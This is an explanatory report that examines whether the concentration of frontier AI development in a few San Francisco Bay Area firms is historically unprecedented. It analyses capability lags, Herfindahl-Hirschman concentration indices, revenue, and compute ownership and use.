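# The concentration of frontier AI development in a few San Francisco Bay Area firms, and whether it has a historical precedent

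## The claim, the firms and the terms

Frontier AI development is the research, training and release of the most capable artificial intelligence models that exist at a given time. A frontier developer is an organisation whose best model is at or near that level. Few organisations qualify, and several of the best known, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, work from the San Francisco Bay Area in northern California. Journalists, investors and researchers have called the result unprecedented, though they do not all mean the same thing by it. Put in full, the claim has four premises:

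1. Only a few firms develop frontier AI.
2. Those firms are in one metropolitan area.
3. Frontier AI is a strategic technology, meaning one that states try to secure, deny to rivals or control because military or economic power depends on it.
4. No earlier strategic technology was so concentrated both among firms and in one place.

The number of firms in an industry is independent of how close together they are. A single company could own a whole industry and run it from forty countries, and a thousand small workshops could compete fiercely in one city. Readers therefore cannot infer location from market shares, or the number of suppliers a customer can choose between from a list of head offices.

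Some policy researchers already assume that the technology is strategic. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an article on export controls, examines what happens when a state controls access to advanced models and concludes that other countries need resilience and some AI capability of their own.

The historical premise is easier to defend than it looks, because a precedent would have to meet all three conditions at once. Each added condition rules out more past cases, and with enough of them any present-day industry becomes unprecedented. Whether the premise holds therefore depends largely on which conditions matter and how closely an earlier case must match to count as a precedent.

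### Three versions of the claim

One version of the claim is about how fast the wealth has appeared. The Economist's *San Francisco, AI capital of the world, is an economic laggard* (2026) begins, "Nowhere in history has created so much wealth so quickly." It reports valuations of nearly $2 trillion for OpenAI and Anthropic combined, and a further $600 billion for 91 other AI "unicorns" in the city (private companies worth more than $1 billion each). Investors set these valuations when they buy stakes in the companies, and the article gives no figure from an earlier boom for comparison. Most of the article is about how little the money has done for the city. Average home values across the metropolis are 15% below their 2022 peak after inflation, and employment in computer systems design has fallen by 13%.

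Andrew McAfee, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says in VnExpress' *AI startups mint new billionaires at record pace* that records going back more than a century show no other fortune-making of this "size and speed". But the same passage includes the rising shares of Microsoft, a Seattle-area company, so the remark seems to describe the AI boom as a whole rather than one city's part in it. In Ynet's *AI companies emerge as the largest creators of billionaires*, McAfee separately says that the people who can build and fund technology companies are all still in Silicon Valley. McNamee, Pfeiffer and Intagliata (2026) make a more modest comparison in the public radio report *The AI boom is the biggest gold rush San Francisco's seen yet*, measuring the city only against its own past.

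Another version of the claim is about capital in one place. Garbarino (2026), in *San Francisco has $2 trillion in AI wealth*, writes that the city has "more innovation capital than anywhere in history". Garbarino runs a property-software company, takes the valuations from The Economist and names no earlier city for comparison. Jain (2026) gives better evidence in *Unicorn Market Cap 2026*, an analysis on the blog of the technology investor Elad Gil. Jain found that the Bay Area had 91% of the combined value of the 97 unicorns that earn most of their revenue from generative AI at the end of 2025, and that no other city had more than 2%. OpenAI alone, at $500 billion, made up about two fifths of the total, so the share depends heavily on where one company has its office. Jain also writes that the value of unicorns in general has "never been more geographically concentrated", but the data cover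 only about six years and exclude public companies such as Google and Meta.

The chief executives of two of the firms have voiced worries about the version of the claim that concerns power in few hands. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told an interviewer he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with a concentration of power that had come about "almost overnight, almost by accident", according to Angelo (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*. Angelo compares the present with the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century, when North American railway companies were strong enough to replace local clock time with four time zones of their own making. This comparison is closer to proposing a precedent than to denying one. Angelo also describes the dominant laboratories as American and Chinese, which is hard to reconcile with a claim about one metropolitan area. Sam Altman of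 OpenAI fears that a handful of companies or people could end up in control in the future, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). An opinion column in the Taipei Times (2024) makes the historical claim bluntly: "No other organizations in history have amassed so much power". Its evidence is Google's share of web searches and the reach of Microsoft's software, neither of which measures frontier AI.

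Scholarly and policy writing comes closest to the full claim on the same subject, power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, describes "unprecedented power concentration" and says that only a handful of companies can afford to train frontier models. It discusses who those companies are and how their advantages compound, but makes no argument from their location. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new institutions, calls power "already heavily concentrated" and counts "perhaps four projects" at the frontier. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs more cautiously write only that AI could enable unprecedented concentration.

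Economists and lawyers have studied the concentration without the superlative. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, considers economies of scale, first-mover advantages and scarce inputs such as data and talent. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) examines how a few companies' control of computing, cloud services and distribution affects rights in the European Union. Searches of research papers and the web found no scholarly source that makes the full claim by combining all four premises. One may exist, but for now the claim is best treated as a set of separate claims that different people have made for different purposes. Proving one would not prove the others. Record valuations, for instance, would not show that there are only a few firms.

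### The firms and their compute

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, follows five companies in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and they serve as a first list of frontier developers:

- OpenAI makes ChatGPT, serves around one billion users and rents nearly all of its computing hardware from cloud providers.
- Anthropic makes the Claude models and also rents nearly all of its hardware.
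- Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, makes the Gemini models and draws on part of its parent's very large stock of chips.
- Meta Superintelligence Labs has the same position inside Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.
- SpaceXAI, earlier called xAI, is the AI business of the rocket company SpaceX, which also rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google.

Epoch AI chose these five with computing power in mind, whereas the definition of a frontier developer depends on what a model can do. A company can buy many chips and still trail, and companies outside the list can get close to the frontier. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Baidu and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, as leading Chinese developers. It reports that by late 2025 models from Moonshot and MiniMax had begun to beat some Western frontier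 models on particular benchmarks. Whether such companies count depends on how loosely the word "near" in the definition is read. A loose reading includes them, which weakens the premise that there are few frontier firms and contradicts the premise that they are all in one metropolitan area.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to research, train and run AI models. Training is the process that sets a model's internal parameters from data. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference, and it uses the same kinds of chip. Since those chips differ widely in speed, a simple count of them would mislead. The H100-equivalent (H100e) solves this by taking one chip, Nvidia's H100, as the yardstick. Its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a coarse number format that is good enough for much AI work, is about two quadrillion operations per second. A chip with double that peak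 counts as 2 H100e, and a fleet's total is the sum over all its chips:

total H100e = sum of (number of chips of each type × that type's peak 8-bit speed ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit speed)

Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory with one million H100e could simultaneously carry out dozens of training runs as large as the one that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Each of the five companies had access to more than half a million H100e by the end of 2025.

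The unit measures peak speed and ignores memory and the connections between chips, which determine how much of that speed a developer gets in practice. Companies usually do not publish how many chips they use, so Epoch AI estimates the number from their disclosures about electrical power, financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centres. Its ranges are therefore wide. Companies also often rent the chips they use, so a ranking by use can look quite different from a ranking by ownership.

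### The Bay Area

Taken literally, the premise about place is false regardless of the firms' addresses, because official statistics divide the Bay Area in two. The US Office of Management and Budget defines metropolitan areas as groups of whole counties. The San Francisco area consists of San Francisco, San Mateo, Marin, Alameda and Contra Costa counties, which includes Oakland and Berkeley. The San Jose area consists of Santa Clara and San Benito counties. Researchers who use federal data follow this division. For example, Brookings, a Washington think tank, lists San Francisco and San Jose separately in its count of generative AI job postings.

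The line between the two metropolitan areas runs through the middle of Silicon Valley. The Japan Times lists the valley's traditional towns as San Jose, Mountain View, Menlo Park and Palo Alto, and places San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, 40 miles to the north. Menlo Park, where Meta has its head office, is in the San Francisco area. Neighboring Palo Alto is in the San Jose area, as is Mountain View, where Google is based. People commute and change jobs across this line every day, and the same federal office joins both areas in a larger "combined statistical area". It is therefore reasonable to treat them as one place, and "Bay Area" here means both.

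Regional planners instead draw the boundary around nine counties, adding Napa, Solano and Sonoma to the north and leaving out San Benito, while Jain refers to a one-hour radius. The choice probably makes little difference for companies as clustered as these. It matters more for jobs or housing, where figures for the city of San Francisco, its metropolitan area and the whole region can lead to different conclusions.

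### The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index

Economists commonly measure concentration among firms with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). With s₁, s₂ and so on standing for the firms' market shares in percent, the formula is:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

One firm with the whole market scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of very many small firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. Take four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent:

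40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

The largest firm has two fifths of the sales and contributes more than half of the index.

A score of 3,000 is easier to interpret when converted into a number of equal-sized firms. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration along the AI supply chain, credits this conversion to the economist Adelman. If n firms are all the same size, each has a share of 100/n percent, and the squares of the shares add up to n × (100/n)², or 10,000/n. Dividing 10,000 by any index therefore gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it. In the example, 10,000 ÷ 3,000 is about 3.3, so the four-firm market is as concentrated as one with 3.3 equal-sized firms.

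Under their 2023 merger guidelines, American competition authorities treat a market as highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800. Five equal firms would exceed that threshold (2,000), but six would not (1,667). Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a merger is presumed unlawful if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points, though the companies can rebut the presumption. The rise equals twice the product of the merging firms' shares, so a merger of the two smallest firms in the example would raise the index by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400 points. The agencies first adopted the 1,800 threshold in 1982, raised it in 2010 and restored it in 2023. The Global Legal Post reports that they kept the 2023 guidelines under the second Trump administration.

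The mark is a screen for mergers, and exceeding it does not establish that firms have market power, the ability to hold prices above the competitive level without losing too many customers. Two firms that each hold half the market score 5,000, yet if their products are interchangeable and buyers can switch quickly, each may have to price close to cost. Akimitsu reviews economists' cautions on this point. One of those economists, Carl Shapiro, notes that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers through competition, and that the reason for the rise has to be judged market by market.

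Measured concentration also depends heavily on how the analyst defines the market. Akimitsu cites research in which concentration in US product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally. The problem is acute for frontier AI because a market of n firms always scores at least 10,000/n. Defining the market as five frontier developers therefore guarantees a score of at least 2,000, which counts as "highly concentrated", whatever their sales. Akimitsu instead measures model use across a dozen providers and gets a score below the "highly concentrated" threshold.

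The same index can be calculated for places. Squaring Jain's 91% share for the Bay Area gives an index of about 8,300 across cities, equivalent to 1.2 equal-sized cities. That is extremely high, but the 1,800 threshold does not apply because cities do not set prices.

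## How concentrated the market for frontier models is

The number of frontier developers depends on how far behind the best model a developer can be and still count as one. Capability indices make it possible to measure that gap in months. The Epoch Capabilities Index is the most useful for this purpose, and Epoch AI publishes scores and release dates for well over a hundred models.

### Counting developers by their lag

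The index combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. A statistical model uses overlapping results to estimate the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each AI model together. According to Epoch AI, scores are meaningful only in comparison with each other. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model of mid-2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

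A developer's lag here means the time since any model first scored higher than that developer's best model. The lags on 2 August 2026 were as follows.

| Developer | Country | Best model | Score | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 1.8 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.9 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 4.9 |
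| Google DeepMind | US | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 154.4 | 7.7 |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | 7.7 |
| SpaceXAI | US | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | 7.7 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 8.4 |
| Thinking Machines | US | Inkling-Small | 150.2 | 9.8 |
| MiniMax | China | MiniMax-M3 | 147.8 | 11.8 |

One developer was at the frontier. Including that developer, two were within three months of the frontier, four within six months and eleven within twelve. Mistral AI of France, the best-placed European developer in the data, was more than nineteen months behind. The cutoff for counting a developer as being at the frontier also determines the lowest possible Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is 5,000 with a three-month cutoff and 909 with a twelve-month cutoff.

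Few people in the industry would accept the six-month count, because it includes two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Alibaba, but leaves out Google. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored less than half a point below the cutoff of 155.1, the best score six months earlier, and its 90% confidence interval runs from 152.5 to 157.1. The intervals for DeepSeek, Meta and SpaceXAI also reach above the cutoff, while those for Moonshot and Alibaba reach slightly below it. The number of developers within six months could therefore be anywhere from two to eight.

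The ranking also changes quickly. By late October Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That was above the best score of three months earlier, so Google was again less than three months behind the frontier. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174, eight points above Gemini 4 Argon.

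A second index, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), has similar results at the top. It combines nine benchmarks of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. In its October ranking, Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models, with scores up to 58. Google came next with 50, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. First place on the individual benchmarks was more evenly spread, with Anthropic leading four, OpenAI two, and Google, Meta and Moonshot one each. But the four Anthropic led make up 55% of the index by weight, and the three led by Google, Meta and Moonshot only 20%.

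OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind seem to qualify as frontier developers on almost any definition, since each has held first place at some point since 2024 and none has stayed far from it for long. Up to eight others qualify under looser definitions. These developers only partly match the five companies whose computing power Epoch AI tracks. Meta and SpaceXAI are among those five, but in August they trailed two Chinese developers that are not.

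### The lag of Chinese and open-weight models

Chinese models and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, overlap only partly, so their lags behind the frontier need separate figures. For example, Alibaba offers Qwen3.7-Max only through its own service, while OpenAI has released an open-weight model called gpt-oss-120b.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. In the August 2026 data, the best Chinese developer, Moonshot, was near the short end of that range. It released Kimi K3 on 16 July, a little over four months after an American model first passed its score. By the same measure, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 lagged by seven months and MiniMax-M3 by nearly ten. When commentators quote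 one figure for China, they are usually describing whichever Chinese company is ahead at the time.

Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The average gap in scores was 8 points, equivalent to about seven months of progress at the usual pace of 14 points a year. The two measures differ when the frontier moves in jumps, because a follower can match a score the leader reached only four months earlier and still be far below the leader's latest release.

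*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a shorter lag for the newest models. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier, and Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

These figures may all make open-weight models look closer to the leader than they are. Developers can tune a model to do well on well-known public benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. In October, Artificial Analysis revised its index to give 60% of the weight to tests whose questions or answers are private, and the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. That is consistent with tuning, but the revision also added harder tests, so tuning may not be the whole explanation. The model 12 points behind was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had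 not yet published. The best models that people could download were 26 points behind and scored below Claude Haiku 5.5, the small model in Anthropic's range.

Cyber capability, or skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, matters especially for the premise that frontier AI is strategic. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on a separate Epoch index for this skill. The top open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

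Government testers have reached similar figures. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as an Anthropic model from February 2026 on narrow exercises, and about as well as one from November 2025 on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack over many steps. That put it four to seven months behind, whereas open-weight models had been six to ten months behind for most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged the same model "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". The two assessments are compatible because, at the current pace, models improve a lot in half a year.

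AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap with the closed frontier has broadly held since July. Moonshot's model matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which was released in June and represents the closed frontier as of that month, on three new cyber ranges. Anthropic had more capable models by the time of the test.

A model half a year behind the frontier can still do things that states care about. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such a model, and its developer cannot recall it. Only a few companies can build the most capable models at any given moment, but a particular capability seems to stay exclusive to them for months rather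 than years.

### What the published concentration indices count

The market for models looks fragmented or highly concentrated depending on what an index counts. Akimitsu reports three concentration scores, and the highest is eleven times the lowest.

| What the index counts | Period | HHI | Equal-sized equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released, by developer | 2025 | about 490 | 20 developers |
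| Usage on OpenRouter, by provider | 20 July 2026 | 1,149 | 9 providers |
| Frontier models released, by developer's country | January to July 2026 | 5,539 | 1.8 countries |

The lowest score comes from counting each model release as one unit of output. A developer that released 8 of 100 frontier models in a year would have a share of 8%, whether or not anyone used them. The sample for 2025 contains 164 models, or about three a week, so "frontier" here is much broader than "close to the best". A developer may also gain share by publishing the same model in several sizes.

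Grouping the same releases by country gives the highest score. It rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, but the 2026 figure rests on only 23 models, and Akimitsu calls it provisional. A score of 5,539 fits a split of 16, 6 and 1 models among three countries, and moving just one model from the first country to the second would lower it to about 5,200. For 2025, the last full year, Akimitsu counts 79 Chinese and 68 American models out of 164. Those shares, 48% and 41%, give an index of just over 4,000. That is well above the 1,800 threshold, though the threshold applies to firms, not countries.

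The middle score comes closest to measuring a market. OpenRouter lets software developers send requests to many companies' models through one account. In July 2026, its largest provider had 19% of usage and no other reached 16%. Akimitsu leaves the smallest providers' squared shares out of the sum, so the platform's true score would be slightly higher.

OpenRouter's customers are a poor sample of AI users. They are mostly programmers, and they chose a service designed to make switching between models easy, so they probably switch more often and care more about price than other customers do. The figures exclude people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that buy directly from a developer or through a cloud provider. Akimitsu describes the data as a snapshot of one platform, not a census. OpenRouter also sells access to the models whose usage it reports.

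The unit of measurement adds a further distortion. OpenRouter counts tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, and a cheap token counts the same as an expensive one. Prices vary widely. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for that model, against a median of $10 for comparable models. Suppose that one provider handles 20% of a platform's tokens and charges ten times as much as everyone else. Its share of customers' spending is then:

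(20 × 10) ÷ (20 × 10 + 80 × 1) = 71%

A market that looks fragmented in tokens can therefore be concentrated in money.

### Revenue

Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, and American developers' models for 33%. But China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* in October 2026. The Chinese total is generous because it includes money the firms earn indirectly through cloud services and advertising.

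That ratio is enough for a rough calculation. Let OpenAI and Anthropic together earn 100 units, so that the six Chinese firms together earn 10. If these eight firms were the whole market, OpenAI and Anthropic would have 91% of it. Assume also that OpenAI and Anthropic earn the same amount and that the six Chinese firms do too. OpenAI and Anthropic then have 45.5% each, the Chinese firms have 1.5% each, and the index is:

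2 × 45.5² + 6 × 1.5² ≈ 4,150

An uneven split between OpenAI and Anthropic would raise it, to about 4,300 if the split were 60 to 40. The split among the Chinese firms hardly affects it because their shares are so small.

The calculation leaves out Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Google's revenue from Gemini is hard to isolate because the company builds the model into its search engine, cloud services and other products. Still, the missing firms could lower the index only so far. Adding a firm reduces everyone else's share, but past a certain size the new firm's own squared share raises the index again. Adding only Google cannot bring the index below about 2,900, whatever Google earns. Adding all three could bring it down to about 1,850, but only if each earned nearly as much from AI as OpenAI or Anthropic does.

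On these assumptions the market is highly concentrated by revenue, though the lower bound is only slightly above the 1,800 threshold. It omits small developers such as Mistral, and including a group of them with only 2% of sales would bring it just under 1,800. Calculating an actual figure rather than a bound would require the AI revenue of all the large firms on a common definition. Sales by companies that resell other developers' models could also be counted twice.

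### Whether a low index means healthy competition

Akimitsu argues that public debate has focused on the wrong part of the industry, because the model layer "remains competitive among firms" and the serious bottlenecks are further up the supply chain, in chips and refined minerals. The indices of 490 and 1,149 are the main evidence for the claim that the model layer is competitive.

The figure of 490 is weak evidence, because counting releases gives a model that trails by a year the same weight as one that leads. Every additional follower makes the market look more competitive, even if no customer would consider its product. If the count includes only models that set a new record on the Epoch index, the concentration index for 2025 is about 5,900, since five of the seven such models came from OpenAI and the other two from Google DeepMind. This count is too narrow to describe the market, because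 it gives Anthropic no weight in a year when many customers used its models. But the gap between the two figures shows that measured concentration depends mostly on how a frontier model is defined.

The usage figure is stronger evidence because it measures what customers chose, and it is consistent with other signs of competition. In October, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 58 for the leading model, at about an eighth of the leader's cost per task. A company with secure market power would have less reason to charge so little for a model that is nearly the best. Programmers on OpenRouter can also switch providers easily, so a developer that raised its prices there could expect to lose business.

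How concentrated the market is depends on what the customer needs. Someone who wants a model to summarize documents may be content with one that is a year behind, and in August 2026 eleven developers could supply one. For a laboratory that wants the best research help available, or an intelligence agency looking for flaws in a rival's software, a year-old model may be no substitute, which leaves two or three firms to choose from. By competition authorities' definitions, these are probably separate markets. The low indices describe the first fairly well, but the claim that frontier AI is unprecedented concerns the second, where the evidence points to much higher concentration.

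### How often the lead changes

Even a market with very few firms can be competitive if they keep overtaking one another. On the Epoch index, the lead changed four times in 2025. OpenAI began the year in front, Google took the lead on 31 March, OpenAI regained it on 16 April, Google took it again on 18 November, and OpenAI was ahead again by 11 December. The only change in 2026, up to early August, came on 9 June, when Anthropic passed OpenAI.

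The firms shared first place less evenly than the number of changes suggests. Google led twice in 2025, for 16 and 23 days, and OpenAI led for the other 326 days. Individual models lose the lead much faster than companies do. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Yet OpenAI held first place for seven months in mid-2025 because it kept releasing better models before another company could overtake it.

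Even the number of changes is uncertain. Epoch AI recalculates all scores as new results come in, and small revisions can reorder models that are nearly level:

- In data from December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was still ahead of GPT-5.2 Pro, which would remove the last of the four changes that year.
- In data from May 2026, Google led for two weeks in February and March of that year, which adds two changes.
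- In data from the middle of 2026, Claude Fable 5 was 0.3 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, so Anthropic's overtaking in June disappears.

The leader therefore changed zero, one or two times in the first half of 2026, depending on the version. The differences were so small that it is more accurate to call the firms level.

Other tests also disagree about the leader. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 joint first. In November it ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first of 74 models, with a score of 65 on its index. The same month, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and biology, but rated it poor at software engineering. They chose those fields because they expect the most capable models to be worth the most there.

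Very few companies compete for the lead in frontier models. Every model that set a record on the Epoch index between March 2023 and August 2026 came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

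## Who owns and who uses the computing power

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, often for years at a time. Either the owner or the renter may decide how a chip is used next year, so neither ownership nor usage figures show who controls the chips.

### Ownership

Most AI chips belong to hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres. Epoch AI estimates that five of them, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents (H100e), a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of those came from TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Chinese companies together held just over 5% of the world total, and their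 share had been shrinking.

Epoch AI estimates who owns AI computing power mainly from the chip sellers' accounts. It estimates how many chips each manufacturer has sold and divides them among the buyers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how it does this for Nvidia, whose chips provide most of the world's AI compute. Nvidia has told investors several times that its top four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Financial analysts have estimated how much each customer buys, and Epoch AI checks their estimates against the customers' capital spending. Analysts' figures gave Meta about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending even though AI was driving that spending up, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. It assigns the chips designed by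 Google and Amazon to those two companies, and all of Huawei's AI chips to China.

The estimates leave out smuggled chips, computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, and chips that Meta and Microsoft design themselves. Epoch AI cites research by Grunewald and Fist estimating that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in 2024. That is about a tenth of the Chinese total, too little to change the ranking. The figures have also changed slightly between versions. When the dataset was new, Epoch AI estimated that the five hyperscalers had about two-thirds of the world's compute, up from about 60%.

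Epoch AI ignores the legal details of ownership, so it may credit a technology company with all of a data centre that outside investors partly own. It counts chips that a developer rents as belonging to the cloud company.

### Use

OpenAI ranks first by computing power used. Epoch AI published these estimates for the end of 2025 in September 2026. The last two columns give each developer's share of the five-company total and of a world total of 16 million H100e.

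| Developer | Compute used (million H100e) | 90% interval | Share of the five | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28.4% | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 25.8% | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19.4% | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10.0% | 3.8% |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first.

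OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its capacity over time, and it did so in units of electrical power: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how to turn gigawatts into H100e:

1. Decide what the gigawatts measure. Epoch AI gives a 90% probability that OpenAI meant the power drawn by the computing equipment alone. If it meant the whole building, including cooling, the estimate for the end of 2025 would fall to just over 1 million H100e.
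2. Work out which chips the power runs. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling about three months earlier.
3. Divide the power by what each type of chip draws, then multiply by its speed relative to an H100.

The mix of chips matters because newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. An H100, with its share of the server and other equipment, draws about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. A newer Nvidia chip, the GB200, draws about 2,090 watts but is 2.53 times as fast. A megawatt runs about 480 GB200s, equal to about 1,210 H100s, or 1,210 H100 equivalents (H100e). OpenAI's mixed fleet averages about 890 H100e per megawatt. After small corrections for rounding and error, Epoch AI puts OpenAI's power at 1,950 megawatts, which gives 1.74 million H100e. OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, converted at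 typical rental prices, gives a similar 1.64 million.

The evidence for Anthropic's computing capacity is weaker. Its power figure, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. About half of that power probably ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computing per watt than Nvidia's newest, so the average falls to about 865 H100e per megawatt. The memo puts Anthropic's capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on compute in 2025. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain some of the difference. Epoch AI also estimates that one Amazon campus built for Anthropic held 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, which makes a company total above one million H100e plausible.

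For Google DeepMind and Meta the calculation starts with what the parent company owns. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 4.98 million H100e, that 69% of it was installed and running, and that DeepMind used 46% of the running chips:

4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.58 million

The last factor is largely guesswork. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, but it does not publish DeepMind's share, which could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. Meta's figure is similarly uncertain because Meta also uses AI chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see. SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because its parent has disclosed how many chips it has, though the documentation gives 635,000 H100e and the September announcement gives 615,000.

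### Two indices from the same estimates

The five developers used 6.13 million H100e. The squares of their unrounded percentage shares are 809, 668, 377, 264 and 101, which add up to a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) among them of about 2,220. This exceeds the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market and is equivalent to 4.5 equal-sized users.

The index is about 2,220, but any five companies would score at least 2,000, so only about 220 points reflect differences in size. Uncertainty in the estimates makes little difference to the conclusion. The index rises only to about 2,800 when each estimate is set to the end of its 90% interval that makes the five companies as unequal as possible.

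The result is very different if the market is all the AI compute in operation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts this at about 16 million H100e. The five developers' combined share is then 38.3%. Each share shrinks to 0.383 of its former size, so its square shrinks by 0.383 squared:

0.383² × 2,220 ≈ 325

This figure covers only the five, and other users add an unknown amount to the full index. If none of them had a larger share than OpenAI's 10.9%, the remaining 61.7% of compute could add at most 61.7 × 10.9, or about 670, and the full index would be below 1,000.

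Both calculations use the same companies and chips, so their results differ only because they draw the market boundary differently. The narrow boundary suits comparisons among the leading American developers, while the wide one is better for judging whether a newcomer could find enough chips to compete. Epoch AI suggests that the other 62% serves smaller model developers, open-weight models, recommendation systems, image and sound generation, biology and robotics. Much of that hardware could also train a frontier model, but a good deal of it is already committed under long-term contracts, so a newcomer could get far less than 62%.

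Epoch AI (2026) also chose its list of five partly for convenience, starting with the largest American developers because it knows that industry best. All Chinese companies together own roughly 1 million H100e, about as much as Meta's laboratory alone uses. Yet Moonshot and Alibaba had better models than Meta in August 2026, so a developer's share of compute is a poor guide to how close it is to the frontier.

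The world total is uncertain. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. Epoch AI's figure of 16 million assumes a three-month delay, and a six-month delay would reduce it to 12 million.

| Assumed delay between sale and use | World total (million H100e) | Share of the five | Their contribution to the HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 31% | about 210 |
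| Three months | 16 | 38% | about 325 |
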